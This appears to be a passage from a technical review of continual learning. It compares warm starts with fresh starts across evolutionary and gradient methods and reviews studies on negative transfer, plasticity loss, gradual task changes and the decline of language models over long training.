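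Reversing the actions on Acrobot and MountainCar directly tested exploration. The GA was the only method that fully learned both action orderings. In both environments, the ES got stuck on the first ordering it solved, and PPO, C-CHAIN and PBT-PPO did the same on MountainCar. Nisioti and colleagues attribute the ES's failure to its perturbed copies scoring almost the same after the switch. On MountainCar, every policy that fails to reach the flag scores exactly −500, so if all 512 copies fail, the update is zero. However, they report in an appendix that the variation in fitness rose at every switch in every population, and they do not reconcile this with their explanation. The ES still stuck to one ordering at every mutation scale at which it learned at all.

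In many other settings, the ES hardly needed to explore. In ten of the fourteen settings compared, it had the highest return of all methods on the next task before any training on that task.

In runs without switches, PPO and most of its variants collected the most reward on the three classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar), MiniGrid and HalfCheetah, so the gradient methods were not weaker learners in general. The GA finished last on Acrobot in these runs, so its success there after switches reflects how it handles change. But no method restarted from random weights at each switch, so the main experiment compares warm starts only with one another.

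### Why the PPO population did better than PPO

PBT-PPO had the best balance among the gradient methods in eight settings. Its diversity collapsed early, so diversity does not explain this result. The members of its population shared one budget of simulated steps, so each made only an eighth as many updates on a task as PPO did.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained a single PPO agent with an eighth of the updates. The table shows learning accuracy when the observation offset changed between tasks, scaled so that 0 is the score of an untrained network and 1 is the score of the best PPO run in each column.

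| Method | Acrobot | MountainCar | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all updates | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| PPO, an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| PBT-PPO | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On Acrobot and MountainCar, PPO's learning accuracy fell over the run, and fewer updates delayed the fall. Part of PPO's deficit in the main comparison therefore comes from training it for so long on each task. But fewer updates were not always better. On HalfCheetah with two alternating offsets, the single agent with an eighth of the updates reached only 0.77, compared with 0.98 for PBT-PPO.

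### Wide regions and overlapping solutions

Nisioti and colleagues explain why the ES retains its ability to solve the old task in terms of a solution's neighbourhood, the region of weights around it that still solves the task. If the neighbourhoods for two consecutive tasks overlap, a small move can solve the new task without losing the old one.

Suppose a policy has a single weight. On the old task, it scores 1 if the weight is between 9.9 and 10.1, 0.9 if it is between −2 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. A method that scores only its exact solution would rank a weight of 10 above a weight of 0. An ES with a mutation scale of 0.5 instead maximises the average score of its perturbed copies. That average is 0.16 with the centre at 10, because only 16% of copies land in the narrow region, and 0.90 with the centre at 0, because almost all copies land in the wide region.

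Suppose the task changes and both regions move up by 1. The weight 10 then scores 0, but the wide region runs from −1 to 3, so the weight 0 still scores 0.9. The warm start already solves the new task, and it still solves the old one because it has not moved.

If the wide region instead moves up by 5, to between 3 and 7, it no longer overlaps its old position. Its near edge is six standard deviations from the ES's centre, so about one copy in a billion lands beyond it. A GA could recover much faster if the old task also had solutions between 4.5 and 5.5 and the archive kept some members there. Those members would already solve the new task, and selection would spread their copies. But the new task gives the same score everywhere from 3 to 7, so the copies can drift out of the part that also solves the old task.

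Similar behaviour appeared in artificial landscapes with two weights and two alternating tasks. When the tasks shared a flat region, the ES settled in it and stayed, while the GA drifted out and ended only 1 of 24 runs there. When deep valleys separated the local optima, the GA could jump across them to a peak that suited both tasks. The ES could do this only with an intermediate mutation scale.

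The GA's advantage disappeared when many weights affected the score. With shallow valleys along 32 or more dimensions, the GA never found the shared peak, while the ES found it in every run. A random jump that changes many weights at once usually makes some of them worse, so even the best mutated copy scores below its parent.

### Measuring the neighbourhoods

Nisioti and colleagues measured a neighbourhood's width by adding random noise to the mean network's weights. The width is the amount of noise, relative to the size of the weights, at which half of 64 perturbed policies no longer solve the task. A policy solves a task if it closes at least half the gap in return between an untrained network and the best method. The shared neighbourhood is the fraction of perturbed policies that solve both the current task and the next one when the noise is 10% of the size of the weights.

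Across the classic control and MiniGrid settings, the ES's neighbourhood was typically 3.9 times as wide as PPO's, the GA's 2.3 times and PBT-PPO's twice. Methods with larger shared neighbourhoods also balanced learning and forgetting better, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation held in a test that shuffled the values only among methods in the same setting, so differences in difficulty between settings do not explain it.

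However, the correlation is limited evidence that wide neighbourhoods cause good retention. If most slightly perturbed copies of a network solve both tasks, the network itself almost certainly does too, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions. The researchers also did not widen the neighbourhoods while keeping the rest of a method the same.

Some of their results suggest that neighbourhood width is not the whole explanation. PBT-PPO's neighbourhoods narrowed during training while its lead over PPO in retained return grew. On Kinetix, the ES learned better than PPO, but noise at the ES's mutation scale made similar shares of ES and PPO policies fail (6% and 7%). Width also does not help without overlap. On Acrobot with reversed actions, the ES's neighbourhood was 4.7 times as wide as PPO's, yet the ES never learned the second action ordering.

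### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Nisioti and colleagues also tested a GA with a form of novelty search that takes scores into account. The search ranks each individual by its average difference in behaviour from the three most similar individuals among those that score at least as well. A weak individual can therefore survive if no better one behaves like it. A separate network learns to represent behaviour as six numbers that summarise what an individual observes during an episode.

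Novelty search helped the GA most clearly on DeepSea, where an agent moves down a 12 × 12 grid and earns a reward only if it moves right at all twelve steps. Each switch randomly changes which action moves the agent right in each cell. The GA found the new path after 57% of switches with novelty search and 11% without it.

The ordinary GA had enough trials to succeed by chance. Random actions succeed once in 4,096 episodes on average, so they would succeed about 75 times in the 307,200 episodes allowed for each task. The GA's low success rate suggests that its members kept trying variants of a few old paths.

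Varied behaviour alone did not ensure high returns. On DeepSea, pairs of agents in the PPO population chose different actions in 42% of test states on average, compared with 25% for the GA with novelty search. But the best PPO agent's average return over the run was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the GA's best individual.

#### When the average network fails

Averaging the networks in a population can hide the benefit of diversity. Novelty search raised the cumulative return of the GA's best individual in four of seven settings and made no significant difference in the other three, but it lowered the return of the mean network in five. The mean of members in separate regions can fall between those regions and solve neither task, as can the child of parents on two different peaks. The mean network therefore understates how well a diverse population recovers, although anyone using the population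 has to identify its best member.

In half of the MountainCar runs without switches, the ordinary GA's mean network never reached the flag, although its best member did. The MountainCar and Kinetix experiments therefore used a modified GA that mutates less while the mean network lags behind the members. A quarter of its offspring always keep the full mutation scale, so the GA results in these two environments come from an algorithm that always reserves some offspring for exploration.

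### Dormant units and growing weights

The evolved networks did not accumulate dormant units. On CartPole with reversed actions, the share of dormant units in PPO's network rose from 14% after the first task to 50% after the last. In the GA and the ES, it averaged 24% and did not rise as the tasks changed. On MountainCar with reversed actions, the GA averaged 46% dormant units, compared with 38% for PPO at the end, yet only the GA learned both orderings.

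The GA's weights also grew by a factor of ten to a hundred in the classic control tasks without loss of plasticity. Rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change which action scores highest, so selection doesn't limit the growth. Such large weights would make a policy-gradient agent's gradients vanish, but mutations can still change an evolved network's behaviour.

Nisioti and colleagues conclude that these symptoms come from gradient-based training, not from changing tasks. Their results do show that changing tasks alone is not enough to produce dormant units, but such units may still slow PPO, which relies on gradients.

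### Sample cost and narrow solutions

Evolution usually needs more trials than gradient learning, and Nisioti and colleagues note that complex tasks often require large populations. Each CartPole task lasted 154 million simulated steps, or 200 generations of evolution. When the task never switched, most PPO methods converged on CartPole within the equivalent of a few dozen generations. But even with tasks a quarter as long, an evolutionary method achieved a balance of learning and forgetting that no gradient method matched on both measures in the three classic control environments.

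On HalfCheetah, the gradient methods earned higher returns than evolution with and without task switches. The robot earns the most reward at one speed, so good solutions are finely tuned. Gradient descent can climb a narrow peak, but an ES averages over it, as it does with the narrow region around 10 in the one-weight example. The number of parameters does not seem to explain evolution's lower returns, because both evolutionary methods beat the gradient methods on Kinetix, where the networks had more than a million parameters, compared with about 20,000 on HalfCheetah.

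### Switching between robot bodies

An evolution strategy (ES) retained much less of what it had learned when each task involved a different robot. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a one-legged hopper, then a swimmer, then a two-legged walker. The robots had separate input layers but shared the rest of the network.

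They measure the harm that earlier tasks do to new learning by

interference = 1 − (best return while learning the task in sequence)/(best return when trained on it alone).

The walker reached 4,681 when trained alone but only 1,094 after the hopper and the swimmer, an interference of 0.77. This measure exaggerates the harm from earlier tasks, because the hopper had an interference of 0.66 even as the first task in a sequence, when no earlier task could have caused it. It reached only 1,200 there, compared with 3,512 when trained alone.

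Comparing the same robot at different positions in the sequence is fairer. The walker reached 3,416 when it came first and between 1,094 and 2,102 when it came later. The hopper usually did almost as well when it came later. The swimmer reached about 360 when it came first or second, but only 55 or 111 when it came third. Pitzalis and colleagues report a single maximum for each order and no measure of variation between repeated runs.

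Replaying old tasks sometimes helped the ES learn new ones. When the walker was trained after the hopper and swimmer, adding 192 evaluations on earlier tasks to a population of 768 raised its best return from 1,094 to 3,545. But the same addition lowered the swimmer's best return from 360 to 281, and with 288 extra evaluations the walker reached only 1,972.

### Learning through a curriculum

A curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks is meant to make each solution a good starting point for the next task. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) found that it can have the opposite effect on PPO. In one test, a network had to decide whether the number of ones in its input was odd. The input started at two bits and grew by one bit, up to six, each time the network answered every case correctly.

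PPO never got past the first level of the curriculum, but it solved the six-bit problem perfectly when trained on it directly. CMA-ES solved every level in sequence, as did NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's structure as well as its weights. NEAT did slightly worse without the curriculum. The researchers had tuned PPO on the six-bit problem, so its settings may have suited direct training better than the curriculum.

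Another test shows that diversity alone is not enough. A simulated robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in order. MAP-Elites, which keeps the best individual for each kind of behaviour (here, each position in the maze), explored the whole maze but earned little reward because its robots did not follow the markers. NEAT reached five markers on average and PPO only one. When a four-legged robot replaced the simple one, NEAT also stopped at the first marker.

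### Keeping several policies for each task

A gradient learner can also start from one of several old solutions. Lillo and Cheney (2026) propose a method for this in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*. PPO first trains a policy on a task, and random mutations of that policy then fill an archive for that task with about 256 policies that also succeed but behave differently. When a new task arrives, the method picks a varied group of candidates from all the archives, trains each briefly, and continues with one that adapts well.

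The archive was tested on five MiniGrid tasks, each visited twice. The table compares it with a fresh start and ordinary fine-tuning for three task orders. Adaptation time is the number of steps, in millions, needed to reach 90% of the average best success rate of training from scratch.

| Task order and measure | Fresh start | Fine-tuning | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard, success rate (%) | 37 | 59 | 71 |
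| Easy to hard, million steps | 7.75 | 6.55 | 3.35 |
| Hard to easy, success rate (%) | 36 | 59 | 90 |
| Hard to easy, million steps | 7.92 | 5.86 | 1.60 |
| Mixed, success rate (%) | 36 | 81 | 93 |
| Mixed, million steps | 7.88 | 3.77 | 0.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did better on average than a fresh start in all three task orders, so a warm start did not generally hinder learning here. The archive did better still, although the adaptation times varied widely. It could already contain a policy that solved the task on a second visit, but this does not explain its whole advantage. In the easy-to-hard order, storing one policy per task and reusing it on the second visit gave a success rate of only 53% and an adaptation time of 5.49 million steps.

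In 35.5% of task pairs, the best policy for the old task did worse on the new task after brief training than another policy that was also competent on the old one. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the best of many noisy scores is often higher than the score of one policy chosen in advance.

The archive lost much of its advantage when Lillo and Cheney added an exploration bonus, which rewarded all the agents for reaching states they had rarely visited in the current episode. With the bonus, shrink and perturb had a slightly higher success rate than the archive (72% versus 68%) and took only slightly longer to adapt (4.25 versus 3.79 million steps). The success rate of agents that started afresh fell from 37% to 30%.

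## When a warm start is slower than a fresh start

Fine-tuning beat a fresh start on average in Lillo and Cheney's MiniGrid tasks, but in other experiments a fresh start did better, sometimes by a wide margin. The result depends on how the new task relates to the old one, how abruptly the environment changes, how long the earlier training lasted and how researchers set up the comparison. Many experiments on adaptation do not include a fresh start.

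### What a fair comparison needs

Warm and fresh starts should get the same budget after the change, and the budget should cover all the work they do. Hasani Shoreh (2020), in *Differential Evolution for Dynamic Constrained Continuous Optimisation*, tested a neural network that predicts where the optimum will move next. Most benchmarks change the problem after a fixed number of evaluations, which would leave the time spent training the predictor uncounted. Hasani Shoreh changed the problem after a fixed number of seconds, so the predictor used up search time. The predictor took about 11% of the time when changes came every second and about 0.5% when they came every 20 seconds.

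If the old solution already exists, the training that produced it can be left out of the comparison, because it is the same whichever start comes next. But if someone trains a network on half the data only to obtain a warm start, the total should include that training.

Warm and fresh starts also need separate tuning, because a learning rate that suits a random network may not suit a trained one. The share of the agent's lifetime used for tuning matters too. *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible With Continual Reinforcement Learning* reports that all the algorithms tested did equally well when tuned over an agent's whole lifetime, but that algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning used only a fraction of it. Tuning a warm start on the changes it will later face can therefore hide its weaknesses.

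A comparison should also state whether the warm start keeps or resets the learning rate and the optimiser's averages. Training schedules often end with a very low learning rate, and a warm start that keeps this rate will be slow for that reason alone. In the earlier example with a single bowl, the warm start needed 44 steps and the fresh start 66, both with a learning rate of 0.1. If the warm start instead keeps a rate of 0.001 from the old schedule, it needs 4,603 steps.

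Finally, the warm start needs to be compared with a fresh start on the same new problem, unless the tasks are equally hard and the first task can serve as the baseline. The measure of recovery should not favour either start. One measure Hasani Shoreh used, the absolute recovery rate, compares later solutions with the first solution found after the change. A restarted population scores well on it partly because its first solution is so poor.

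### Tasks that make the next one harder

A warm start can fail at a task that a new network learns easily. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) studied this form of negative transfer in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot manipulation tasks. They trained with PPO and SAC, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3 million steps on each task.

In the first experiment, both algorithms learned the push-wall and window-close tasks well from scratch. But after learning a third task, sweep-into, both failed completely at push-wall. The same networks then did much better on window-close, the last task in the sequence.

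This recovery is hard to explain if changing tasks simply damaged the network, since that damage should have affected window-close too. The usual indicators of plasticity loss were also mixed during push-wall. The networks had many dormant units and a low feature rank, but their weights were still changing and the loss still had many directions of curvature. With four methods for protecting plasticity, including ReDo, success on push-wall was still well below that of a fresh start.

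Ahn and colleagues then selected 24 tasks that both PPO and SAC could learn from scratch, sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names, and trained agents on one task followed by another. They tested 39 pairings of groups with each algorithm and ten random seeds, for a total of 780 runs. PPO generally lost more than SAC from starting with an old policy.

The order of the tasks also mattered. With SAC, tasks in the Push group did little harm to later tasks but were hard for agents to learn after other tasks. Sweep tasks both caused and suffered negative transfer, while Plate tasks rarely did either. A single similarity score for two tasks could not predict these results, because it would be the same whichever task came first.

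Longer sequences lowered success rates the most. The table shows the average difference in success rate, in percentage points, between learning a task as part of a sequence and learning it from scratch. Ahn and colleagues chose the easy sequences to have little negative transfer and the hard sequences to have a lot.

| Method | SAC, easy | SAC, hard | PPO, easy | PPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
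| Fine-tuning | −9.6 | −50.0 | −37.9 | −62.4 |
| Imitating old policies on old tasks | −5.7 | −51.3 | −42.5 | −60.8 |
| The same, with InFeR | −11.7 | −50.3 | −7.5 | −46.2 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.2 | −4.1 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The second row shows that negative transfer is distinct from forgetting. Training the network to keep imitating its old policies nearly eliminated forgetting but did not help the agent learn new tasks. InFeR, a method for preserving feature rank, removed most of PPO's performance loss on the easy sequence but much less on the hard one. Loss of plasticity may therefore explain much of the negative transfer in some sequences, but it does not explain the collapse on push-wall.

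Reset & Distill trains a randomly initialised agent on each new task. It then trains a second network to imitate both this agent and stored examples of how earlier agents behaved. Because the new agent is neither harmed nor helped by old tasks, we would expect a transfer score near zero.

Even a randomly initialised network did not learn push-wall when its inputs also included features from a network trained on the old task, though it learned the task without them. The new network had no dead units or oversized weights of its own, so in this case the harm came from the old features.

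Ahn and colleagues attribute negative transfer to dissimilar tasks, but they did not measure similarity, and they point out that tasks in the same group can differ greatly. Their experiments show that the previous task matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

Their measure also leaves little room for a warm start to score well. They chose tasks that a fresh start learns almost perfectly within 3 million steps, so a warm start that reached the same success rate in a tenth of the time would have a transfer score of about zero. In Lillo and Cheney's MiniGrid tasks, by contrast, the fresh start failed most of the time, so fine-tuning had plenty of room to do better. Part of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from how hard the new tasks are to learn from scratch.

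The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that methods designed to increase positive transfer did not solve the problem either. It also includes results from Atari games and DeepMind Control, a set of simulated control tasks.

### Continuing, adding diversity or restarting

Evolutionary algorithms have a third option between keeping the old population and discarding it, which is to add diversity. Hasani Shoreh compared all three using differential evolution, an algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. It picks three members of the population at random and computes

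v = x₀ + F(x₁ − x₂),

where F is a scale factor, here between 0.2 and 0.8. It then mixes v with a fourth member and keeps the result if it is better than that member.

This algorithm is especially vulnerable to convergence because the spread of the population determines the size of its steps. If all members lie within 0.001 of one another in every coordinate, v cannot differ from x₀ by more than 0.0008 in any coordinate.

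The tests used populations of 20 and problems with 30 parameters, each between −5 and 5. The problem changed 100 times, at intervals of 1 to 20 seconds, or roughly 2,000 to 45,000 evaluations. One option was to rescore the old population and continue. The alternatives included random immigrants, hypermutation and a complete restart.

The table gives the average error over all generations (lower is better) for the sphere function, which is shaped like a single bowl. In the first two kinds of change, a moving constraint shifts the boundary of the permitted solutions. In the other two, the optimum itself moves.

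| Change and interval | Continue | Random immigrants | Hypermutation | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint moves at random, 1 s | 546.6 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 46.5 |
| Constraint moves at random, 20 s | 545.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Constraint moves in a pattern, 1 s | 10.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Constraint moves in a pattern, 20 s | 12.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Optimum drifts steadily, 1 s | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
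| Optimum drifts steadily, 20 s | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Optimum jumps, 1 s | 3,541 | 733 | 626 | 549 |
| Optimum jumps, 20 s | 4,256 | 74 | 69 | 54 |

Continuing beat restarting only when the changes were fairly small and, in most of these cases, frequent. When the optimum jumped, restarting had the lowest error of the four options at both intervals. For random changes to the constraint, adding diversity worked better than continuing or restarting because it kept useful parts of the old population and still let the search move.

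The same comparison gave similar results on two harder functions, one with a curved valley and one with many local optima. Across all three functions and four kinds of change, restarting had a lower error than continuing in 8 of 12 cases with one second between changes, and in 10 of 12 with twenty seconds. Random immigrants or hypermutation beat restarting in 9 cases at the shorter interval but only 6 at the longer one, where a restarted population can use the extra time to make up for its poor start.

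Extra time did not help the continuing population in the same way. When the optimum jumped, the population's average error on the sphere function rose by 20% as the interval between changes grew from 1 to 20 seconds. A longer interval lets the population converge more tightly, so it has less variation left to respond with.

The continuing population recovered slowly and also had a low success rate, the share of changes after which a method comes within 10% of the optimum before the next change. Most other methods came that close after nearly every change, except on the function with many local optima.

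The tests with a neural network suggest that the continuing population mainly lacked variation. Replacing five of its worst members with predicted solutions cut its error from 545.6 to 3.5 when the constraint moved at random every 20 seconds. The constraint's movements followed no pattern that a network could learn, so most of the benefit probably came from adding different solutions to the population.

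More diversity did not always help, however. Crowding, which makes new candidates compete with the members most similar to them, was the best method in Hasani Shoreh's earlier two-dimensional tests but was often among the worst in 30 dimensions. When the constraint moved in a pattern every second, crowding had an error of 68.4 on the sphere function, almost seven times that of simply continuing.

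These results may not apply to algorithms that can increase their own step size. Every method used the same basic settings, so tuning each one separately could change some of the closer results. In the steady-drift test, the optimum reached the edge of the search space about halfway through the run and stayed there, which made the test easier for a continuing population than if the drift had lasted the whole run.

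Newer benchmarks do not always compare a warm start with a fresh one. *A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* compares four specialised algorithms as objectives are added and removed. With 25 generations between changes, an algorithm that keeps separate archives for quality and diversity performed best in several of the tests with mild changes. With 50 or 100 generations, an algorithm that transfers old knowledge performed best in most tests, although a method built for severe changes came close when the number of objectives changed by more. The comparison includes neither a restart nor plain continuation, so it can't show whether transferring solutions was faster than starting again.

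### Gradual and abrupt changes

Liu and Mou tested whether spreading a change over many small steps prevents a network from losing plasticity. Blending old and new images, as described earlier, works when each old image has a matching new one. For random labels, Liu and Mou instead moved each target first from the old label towards equal probabilities for all classes, then towards the new label.

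With ten classes, the old label has a target probability of 0.55 a quarter of the way through the change, and every other label has 0.05. Halfway through, all ten labels have 0.1. At three quarters, the new label has 0.55. The network therefore becomes less confident in the old answer before it has to learn the new one, which avoids the large errors that can turn units off after an abrupt change.

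Their third method, task sampling, gradually replaces old examples with new ones. It does not require matching pairs, so it can connect any two datasets as long as the old data are still available.

The proof shows how small the steps have to be. Suppose the old minimum is 10 units from zero and the basin around it has a radius of 1. One version of the condition lets the minimum move by up to 0.476 if training has already brought the weights within 0.476 of the old minimum. The weights are then at most 0.952 from the new minimum, which is the radius guaranteed for the new basin. Training has to bring them close to the new minimum before the next step. If the basin kept its size, moving the minimum by 10 units would take at least 21 such steps.

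Liu and Mou used four kinds of task, each with its own sequence of changes:

- **Random image labels.** On handwritten digits, an ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 abrupt changes. Gradual label changes preserved accuracy better than any of the existing repairs they tested, with a minor decline after task 35. They also worked well on two larger image datasets.
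- **Random text pairs.** A one-block language model had to memorise arbitrary outputs for strings of random letters. Its training score declined under abrupt changes, and task sampling preserved it best.
- **Shuffled pixels.** Test accuracy on images of handwritten characters fell by only about 10% over 100 abrupt changes. Blending and task sampling had the highest accuracy at the end, but the existing repairs also prevented most of the decline.
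- **A letter cipher.** Each output letter depended on two neighbouring input letters. After 50 abrupt changes, the language model's test score had fallen to 20%. Task sampling and spectral regularisation both kept the score high.

Smaller steps preserved more plasticity on the cipher task as well as on the digits. Splitting each change into only two steps reduced the loss of plasticity on both tasks but did not prevent it. The loss surface also stayed less sharply curved, as their explanation predicts.

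None of these experiments includes a separate fresh start for comparison. But with random labels every task is equally hard, so the 100% accuracy on the first digit task shows what a new network can achieve on any of the digit tasks. After 50 abrupt changes, the warm start was far worse than a fresh start with the same number of training passes. With gradual changes, it stayed close to the fresh start for most of the sequence.

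Liu and Mou trained every method on the digit tasks for 240 passes per task, but they do not specify whether this includes the 50 intermediate steps in each change. If it doesn't, some of the benefit could come from additional training. Someone whose environment has already changed would also have to decide whether training on intermediate problems is worth the time, since nobody needs their solutions.

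### Length of earlier training

A longer period of earlier training can first help and later hurt. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, published by researchers at the company Zyphra in June 2026, measures both effects in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, from 5 billion tokens of text in each language. Training continued for up to 48 cycles through all eight languages. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy, so the original model never learned any Vietnamese.

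They measured the area under the curve of the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text during this training. A smaller area means the copy learned faster or reached a lower loss. They also reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate warm-up for every language, so outdated averages in the optimiser cannot explain a later decline.

The smallest models, with 5 million and 12 million parameters, became worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The larger models improved at first, with the area falling by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest, but all of them eventually got worse.

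The onset of the decline approximately followed the power law

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of language tasks, each with 5 billion tokens, before the decline begins. Doubling the number of parameters delays the onset by a factor of 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. For the 314-million-parameter model, the formula gives about 138 tasks, or 17 cycles.

Larger models can therefore train for longer before they decline, but not in proportion to their size. The formula gives about 4,500 tokens per parameter for a model with 5 million parameters, and about 1,800 for one with a billion. These estimates are rough because the effect was so small that differences between languages obscured it. The researchers had to smooth the measurements and use only those taken after training on languages that helped with Vietnamese to a similar degree.

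This study measures each model against its own performance after one cycle. A rising curve therefore shows that a model learns Vietnamese less well than it did then, but it may still learn better than a randomly initialised network. Suppose a fresh model averages a loss of 4.0 while learning Vietnamese, and a model that has completed one cycle averages 3.6. If further training raised the second model's average loss by 2%, it would be 3.67, still well below the fresh model's. The loss would have to rise by more than 11% before a fresh start was better.

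#### Decline without a change of task

The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes, though they may make it happen sooner. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of mixed text to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

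Gradual changes prevented most of the damage over Liu and Mou's 50 to 100 short tasks, but training for long enough might still reduce plasticity even if the data never changed.

No single internal change explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model got worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but performance continued to decline. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use, began to spread their attention almost evenly or to concentrate it on very few tokens, but these changes did not consistently match the decline either.

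#### Overtrained language models

Springer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models trained on a fixed collection of text. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* reports that their models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had first trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline beyond that point.

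The power law is consistent with both results, putting the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. But this is a weak test, because these models are more than 3 and 22 times as large, respectively, as any used to derive the law. The two studies also used different measures. Springer and colleagues looked at performance after fine-tuning, while the Vietnamese test also reflects how fast a model learns.

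Springer and colleagues' result supports choosing an earlier checkpoint of the same model in some cases. It does not support starting from random weights, because they compared shorter pretraining with longer pretraining.

### Pretrained models and related tasks

Pretrained models are the strongest evidence that old solutions don't generally slow adaptation. A language model that has learned grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning can often adapt to a related task with far fewer examples than a randomly initialized network, which would have to learn all of this from scratch. Han and colleagues' small GPT model, for example, did better when it kept its old weights than after a full reset.

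The Vietnamese tests show some benefit even when the new language is not closely related to the old ones. The researchers chose Vietnamese to limit how much the models could transfer, yet the larger models still learned it better after several cycles than after one. The benefit also depended on the most recent training language, and English consistently led to better results on Vietnamese than any other language did. Since the measurements begin after the first cycle, they leave out any advantage the models had gained over a random network by then.

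The amount of new data affects whether a warm start keeps its advantage. In Ash and Adams's tests with pairs of image datasets, the fresh start often overtook the warm start as the second dataset grew. A randomly initialized network has to learn general features from the new data, which requires enough examples.

A pretrained model may still give the new behaviour too little probability to sample it, as in the film quotation experiment, or may have trained for so long that an earlier checkpoint would adapt better. But these problems don't justify starting from a random network if that network is even less likely to succeed.

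### Conditions and their effects

The table lists the main comparisons, including several from earlier sections. Effects are relative to a fresh start unless the table gives another baseline.

| Condition | Effect of starting from the old solution | Study | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| New robot task that is easy to learn from scratch | Often worse, depending on the previous task and the algorithm | Ahn and colleagues | Final success after a fixed number of steps |
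| New grid task that is hard to learn from scratch | Better on average | Lillo and Cheney | Speed and final success |
| Optimum jumps, converged population | Much worse | Hasani Shoreh | Average error, which mixes speed and quality |
| Constraint moves in a pattern, little time between changes | Better | Hasani Shoreh | Average error, which mixes speed and quality |
| One target bit changes in LeadingOnes | Saves less than half the time on average, and almost nothing if an early bit changes | Doerr and colleagues, with the estimate given earlier | Speed |
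| Many abrupt changes of random labels | Much worse than on the first task | Liu and Mou | Final training accuracy |
| The same changes in small steps | Close to the first task for most of the sequence | Liu and Mou | Final training accuracy |
| More cycles of earlier language training | Better at first in larger models, later worse, relative to one cycle | *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* | Loss throughout training, which mixes speed and quality |
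| Very long pretraining of a billion-parameter model | Worse than after shorter pretraining | Springer and colleagues | Final quality after fine-tuning |
| More images of the same kind, little regularisation | Faster but less accurate on unseen images | Ash and Adams | Speed and final quality |
| Pretrained language model, related text | Better than a full reset | Han and colleagues | Final quality |
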